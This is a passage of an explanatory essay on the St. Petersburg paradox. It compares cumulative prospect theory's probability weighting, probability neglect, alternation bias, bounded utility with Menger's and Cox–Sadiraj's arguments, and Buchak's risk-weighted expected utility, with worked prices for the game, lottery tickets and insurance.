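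Ignoring very rare events is hard to reconcile with buying lottery tickets, because al-Nowaihi and Dhami apply the same weighting function to gains and losses. A person who ignores a 1-in-1,000 flood should also ignore a 1-in-14-million jackpot. They mention evidence that some people attend mainly to the probability of a loss and others to its size, so perhaps the people who skip flood insurance are not those who buy lottery tickets. If they are the same people, the probability below which they ignore events has to be very low, and the game is again worth a lot. For example, the game was worth about $50 to the person considered earlier, who is just willing to accept every fair ticket from 1 in 8 down to 1 in 14 million. If that person gave no weight to anything rarer, the game would still be worth about $32.

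The price falls slowly as people neglect larger probabilities. If we keep the 1992 curve but give zero weight to any chance below 1 in 1,024, the game is worth about $41. To bring it down to about $7.40, a person would have to ignore every chance below 1 in 16, including the 5% chance of $100 that the median student in 1992 valued at $14. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) finds support for the old conjecture that people neglect small probabilities in this game. But if they do, they seem to neglect chances here that they overweight in simpler gambles.

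### Misjudging the coin

One explanation for such a difference is alternation bias, the tendency to expect heads and tails to alternate more often than they do. Someone with this bias underestimates the probability of long runs of tails, which all the large prizes depend on. Kaivanto (2008), in *Alternation bias and the parameterization of cumulative prospect theory*, objects that requiring α to be below γ fundamentally changes CPT's parameters.

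To see how strong the bias must be to make the CPT sum finite, suppose a person believes that tails follows tails with probability q instead of 1/2. Each late term of the sum is then 2^α × q^γ times the previous one. With the 1992 estimates, the sum is finite only if q is below about 0.37. At q = 0.40 the terms still grow by about 5% per toss, and at q = 1/3 the game is worth about $27. A bias that gets stronger as the run gets longer would lower the price further.

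This approach does not change v or w, so CPT's account of lottery tickets and insurance stays the same, including its excessive prices for very long odds. It also does not help with gambles whose probabilities people are told, such as Rieger and Wang's examples with a finite expected value and an infinite CPT value.

Hayden and Platt's experiment counts against it as a full explanation of the low bids. In their survey, they told people that the first head comes on the first toss with probability 50%, on the second with 25% and on the third with 12.5%. They also asked the 20 students who played for real money to give the probability of each prize from $1 to $64. All 20 answered correctly, but their median bid was still $1.75.

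## Bounded utility and risk-weighted expected utility compared with the finite-slope repair

Giving the probability weighting function a finite slope at zero makes the value of the St. Petersburg game finite by changing the weights on probabilities. Bounded utility, a much older remedy, instead caps the utility of any prize, however large. Rieger and Wang included such a bound among their remedies for CPT, and others have defended it as a requirement of rationality. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a theory of rational choice, also changes the weights, but it typically gives unlikely large prizes less weight than their probability, whereas Pfiffelmann gives them more.

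### Menger's argument and Arrow's reply

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that Bernoulli's answer works only for some schedules of prizes. If a utility function has no upper limit, then for every n there is a prize x_n with a utility of at least 2^n. In a coin game that pays x_n when the first head comes on toss n, every toss adds at least 2^(−n) × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. For Bernoulli's logarithm, prizes of e^(2^n) dollars are enough. The first four are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million.

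In *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, Cox and Sadiraj (2008) extend the argument to CPT and other theories that weight probabilities. If the value of each prize is at least 1 divided by its decision weight, every toss again adds at least 1 to the game's value. This works for any weighting function that gives every toss positive weight, so a finite slope at zero cannot rule out all infinite values.

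Arrow's reply was to admit only gambles with a finite expected value. This keeps expected utility finite because a concave utility function never rises above its tangent lines, so u(x) is at most a + cx for some constants a and c, and expected utility is at most a plus c times the expected value. The same restriction works in CPT if w is continuous and has a finite slope at zero, because w(p) then never exceeds some constant S times p. The CPT value of a gamble over gains is therefore at most S times its expected utility under v, which the restriction keeps finite for any concave v.

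The reply does not cover the St. Petersburg game. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports Hájek and Smithson's answer to the objection that nobody could honour such a game. They argue that the expectation is still infinite if a player gives even a tiny probability to the promise being kept. A descriptive theory should cover the game in any case, because people do name prices for it.

### Value functions with a ceiling

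Decision weights for gains are never negative and add up to at most 1, so if v(x) never exceeds M, the CPT value never exceeds M for any weighting function w. This bound holds for every game, including Menger's.

Cramér suggested a ceiling on utility in his 1728 letter, writing that winnings beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure. If utility is linear up to $17 million and flat after that, the game is worth a little above $25 with unweighted probabilities. If v(x) is instead x^0.88 up to 2^24 dollars (about $17 million) and flat after that, the 1992 weights raise the price to about $800. A low price under CPT therefore needs a ceiling that affects much smaller prizes.

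De Giorgi and Hens (2006), in *Making prospect theory fit for finance*, propose v(x) = 6.52 × (1 − e^(−0.2x)) for gains, and a similar curve for losses with 14.7 in place of 6.52, which keeps loss aversion at about 2.25. Their main reasons come from finance. With the power function, an investor who can borrow freely always wants to borrow without limit to buy some portfolio, and small changes in the parameters drastically change which portfolio the investor chooses. The exponential function avoids both problems, and it can also explain why investors sell winning stocks too early and hold losing ones too long. De Giorgi and Hens presume that the evidence for the 1992 curve mainly concerns its shape near zero, and they cite experiments in which people were usually risk averse about larger amounts.

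The unit of money determines where this ceiling matters. v reaches half its maximum at about $350 if x is measured in hundreds of dollars, and at about $35,000 if x is measured in tens of thousands. With the 1992 weights, a 5% chance of $100 is worth $12 under the low ceiling and $13 under the high one, and a 95% chance is worth $78 and $79. The students' median answers in 1992 were $14 and $78, which hardly help to choose between the two ceilings. Yet the St. Petersburg game is worth $27 under the low ceiling and $185 under the high one.

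### What a ceiling costs

If winning nothing has zero utility, a 50% chance of any prize has at most half the maximum utility under plain probabilities. A person will therefore never give up a sure gain worth more than half the maximum for a 50% chance of a prize, however large. The 1992 weights lower this threshold to 42% of the maximum, because they give a 50% chance a weight of only 0.42. Under the low ceiling, a person would take a sure $273 over a 50% chance of a billion dollars, and under the high ceiling the sure amount is about $27,300.

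Cox and Sadiraj prove that every bounded function has this consequence, in expected utility theory as well as CPT. One of their examples uses a functional form that economists often fit to experimental choices. In it, an expected utility maximiser prefers $77 for certain to an even chance of winning nothing or a prize of any size. With the 1992 weight, about $55 would be enough. They conclude that a theory that allows unlimited prizes implies either infinite values for some games or implausible risk aversion.

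A defender of bounded utility can set the ceiling higher. If utility is linear up to $17 million and constant above that, a sure gain must exceed $8.5 million to be better than an even chance of any prize, however large, and many people would find that reasonable. This is a good reply for expected utility theory, where the game is still worth only about $25, but under CPT a ceiling that high puts the price back in the hundreds of dollars.

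Unbounded functions can also imply absurd caution. Cox and Sadiraj find that power-function estimates other researchers fitted to real choices imply a preference for 40 cents over an even chance of $77. But a large enough prize would still tempt a person with those preferences, whereas no prize would be large enough if the function had a ceiling.

Caution about small stakes can also imply absurd caution about large ones. Matthew Rabin showed that an expected utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) tested whether people are cautious at every level of wealth. They gave 590 students 28 choices that included a safe amount. As that amount rose from $15 to $135, the estimated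 chance of choosing it fell from 68% to 33%, so Rabin's premise failed for these students. This result helps defend expected utility theory against Rabin's argument, but it doesn't help defend bounded utility, because Harrison and colleagues accept that a bounded function is enough by itself to produce absurd caution about large stakes.

The normative case for a ceiling rests on the axioms of expected utility theory. One of them, continuity, requires that if B is better than A and worse than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If a game has infinite utility, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it is better than any sure amount, so no such mixture exists. Menger showed that unbounded utility allows such games, so anyone who applies continuity to all gambles must accept a ceiling. That may instead be a reason to weaken the axioms. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded*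 offers a modified version of Leonard Savage's axioms that permits unbounded utility.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak set out a different theory of rational choice in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In expected utility theory, a person can be risk averse about money only if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Buchak objects that people can be cautious for two different reasons. One coffee drinker cannot tolerate more than one cup, while another enjoys every cup equally but will risk a guaranteed cup only for a very valuable chance of more. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, so expected utility theory must represent both with the same kind of concave utility function. Buchak instead gives the second drinker a linear utility function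 and a separate risk function r.

To value a gamble, rank its outcomes from the worst, x_1, to the best. Its risk-weighted expected utility is u(x_1) plus the sum, over i = 2, 3, …, of

r(probability of getting at least x_i) × [u(x_i) − u(x_(i−1))].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. With a convex function such as r(p) = p², the less likely an improvement is, the less it counts relative to its probability. According to Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), Buchak argues that sensible reasoning about means and ends requires every possible improvement to count for something, but not in proportion to its probability. The theory also permits the Allais choices.

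In the St. Petersburg game, the player is sure of $2, has a 1/2 chance of at least $2 more, a 1/4 chance of at least another $4, and so on. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, the value is

2 + (1/4 × 2) + (1/16 × 4) + (1/64 × 8) + … = 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3.

The game is therefore worth exactly $3, which is close to what Hayden and Platt's participants bid once their bids are doubled to match the stakes. The same function is less accurate for the short games that Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt offered. It values the three-toss game at about €1.88, yet 80% of participants paid €2.75 to play. This counts against p² as a description of those people, but not against Buchak's theory, which concerns what is rational and allows different people to have different risk functions.

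When the sum is regrouped by prizes, it ranks and weights outcomes as CPT does for gains, with r in place of w. Easwaran notes that the formula is identical to the one John Quiggin proposed in 1982 to describe behaviour. But p² has a slope of zero at zero, so it underweights unlikely good outcomes. It values a 1-in-14-million chance of $14 million at one fourteen-millionth of a dollar. The owner of the $300,000 house would pay about $600 to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it, twice the fair premium. The function therefore explains why people buy insurance but not why they buy lottery tickets. A concave function such as r(p) = √p would make tickets attractive but would also make the St. Petersburg game infinitely valuable again.

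### Objections to Buchak's theory

Larger prizes make the game's value infinite again, even with r(p) = p². If the game pays 4^n dollars, the sum is 4 + (1/4 × 12) + (1/16 × 48) + … = 4 + 3 + 3 + …, which grows without limit. Buchak acknowledges the problem, and *The St. Petersburg Paradox* concludes that the theory must treat some chances as too small to matter. That fits badly with Buchak's argument, which requires r to be strictly increasing so that every improvement counts. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring tiny chances by arguing that rationality cannot require infinite precision. At most, this shows that it is permissible to ignore them, so a person who chose not to could still rationally pay a huge sum to play.

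The $3 price also assumes that the player faces no other risk. In Buchak's theory, outcomes are strictly the player's total fortunes, not separate winnings. Suppose the player also has an even chance of inheriting 2^20 dollars, about $1.05 million. With the same r and u, the game is then worth about $12. If the player doesn't inherit, most of the game's prizes improve fortunes in the lower half of the player's range, and p² discounts gains there much less. Buchak can accept this result, since a small gamble matters less to someone who already faces a large one. But the result means that r alone does not determine the game's price.

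Critics also object that people who follow the theory may fail to carry out their own plans. The three-toss game pays €2, €4 or €8, or nothing after three tails. Before the first toss, a person with r(p) = p² values the game at €1.88, and so would rather commit to selling the rest of it for €2 if the first toss is tails, which guarantees €2 either way. After tails, however, that person values the rest of the game at €2.50 and refuses to sell. This conflict does not arise for p² in the unlimited game, because the rest of the game is worth $6 both before and after the first tail. Defenders of such theories argue either that the inconsistency can be avoided or that it is not irrational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

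Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that Buchak's theory is unnecessary because orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory allows. One way to do this is to describe outcomes more finely, so that winning $2 after turning down a safe alternative counts as a different outcome from simply winning $2. According to a review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchak rejects this kind of redescription for the Allais choices. A common worry is that if outcomes can be redescribed freely, expected utility theory no longer rules out any preferences.

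### How fast the prizes can grow

One inequality shows how much protection each approach gives. Suppose that prizes grow as b^n, that v(x) = x^α, and that decision weights shrink like 2^(−κn). Each late prize then has b^α times the value of the one before and 2^(−κ) times its weight. The total is finite only if

α × log2(b) < κ.

For the 1992 function, κ is γ, which gives Blavatskyy's condition when b is 2. For a finite positive slope at zero, κ is 1, and for r(p) = p² it is 2. With α = 0.88, the value is finite if the prizes grow by a factor of less than about 1.62 per toss under the 1992 function, 2.20 under a finite slope and 4.83 under p². The St. Petersburg game has a factor of 2, only slightly below the limit for a finite slope. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's function, whose weights shrink faster than any power of p, gives a finite value for every b, but not for prizes that grow as fast as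 Menger's construction allows. As long as every positive probability gets some weight, only a bound on v makes the value of every game finite.

The table below compares the prices. The first three rows use the 1992 weights, but in the first row both the gain and loss curves are straightened below a probability of 1 in 1,024. The ticket, with an expected value of $1, and the house insurance, with a fair premium of $300, are the same as before.

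| Approach | Prizes of 2^n | Prizes of 4^n | Lottery ticket | House insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite slope of 14.6 for gains, v = x^0.88 | $161 | infinite | $2.23 | $1,316 |
| Exponential v, half its maximum at $350 | $27 | $102 | $0.02 | $4 |
| Exponential v, half its maximum at $35,000 | $185 | $2,780 | $2.19 | $420 |
| Buchak's formula, r(p) = p², linear u | $3 | infinite | almost nothing | $600 |

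Pfiffelmann wants to describe what people do, so a theory must explain why they buy lottery tickets and insurance. The low ceiling explains neither, because it makes a ruined house hardly worse than a loss of a few thousand dollars. Buchak's theory is about what is rational, and a rational person may well refuse lottery tickets, so the low ticket price is no objection to it. The high ceiling comes closest to what Pfiffelmann wanted from a finite slope. It makes both the ticket and the insurance attractive and keeps the value of every game finite, but it gives the St. Petersburg game an even higher price than the finite slope does.
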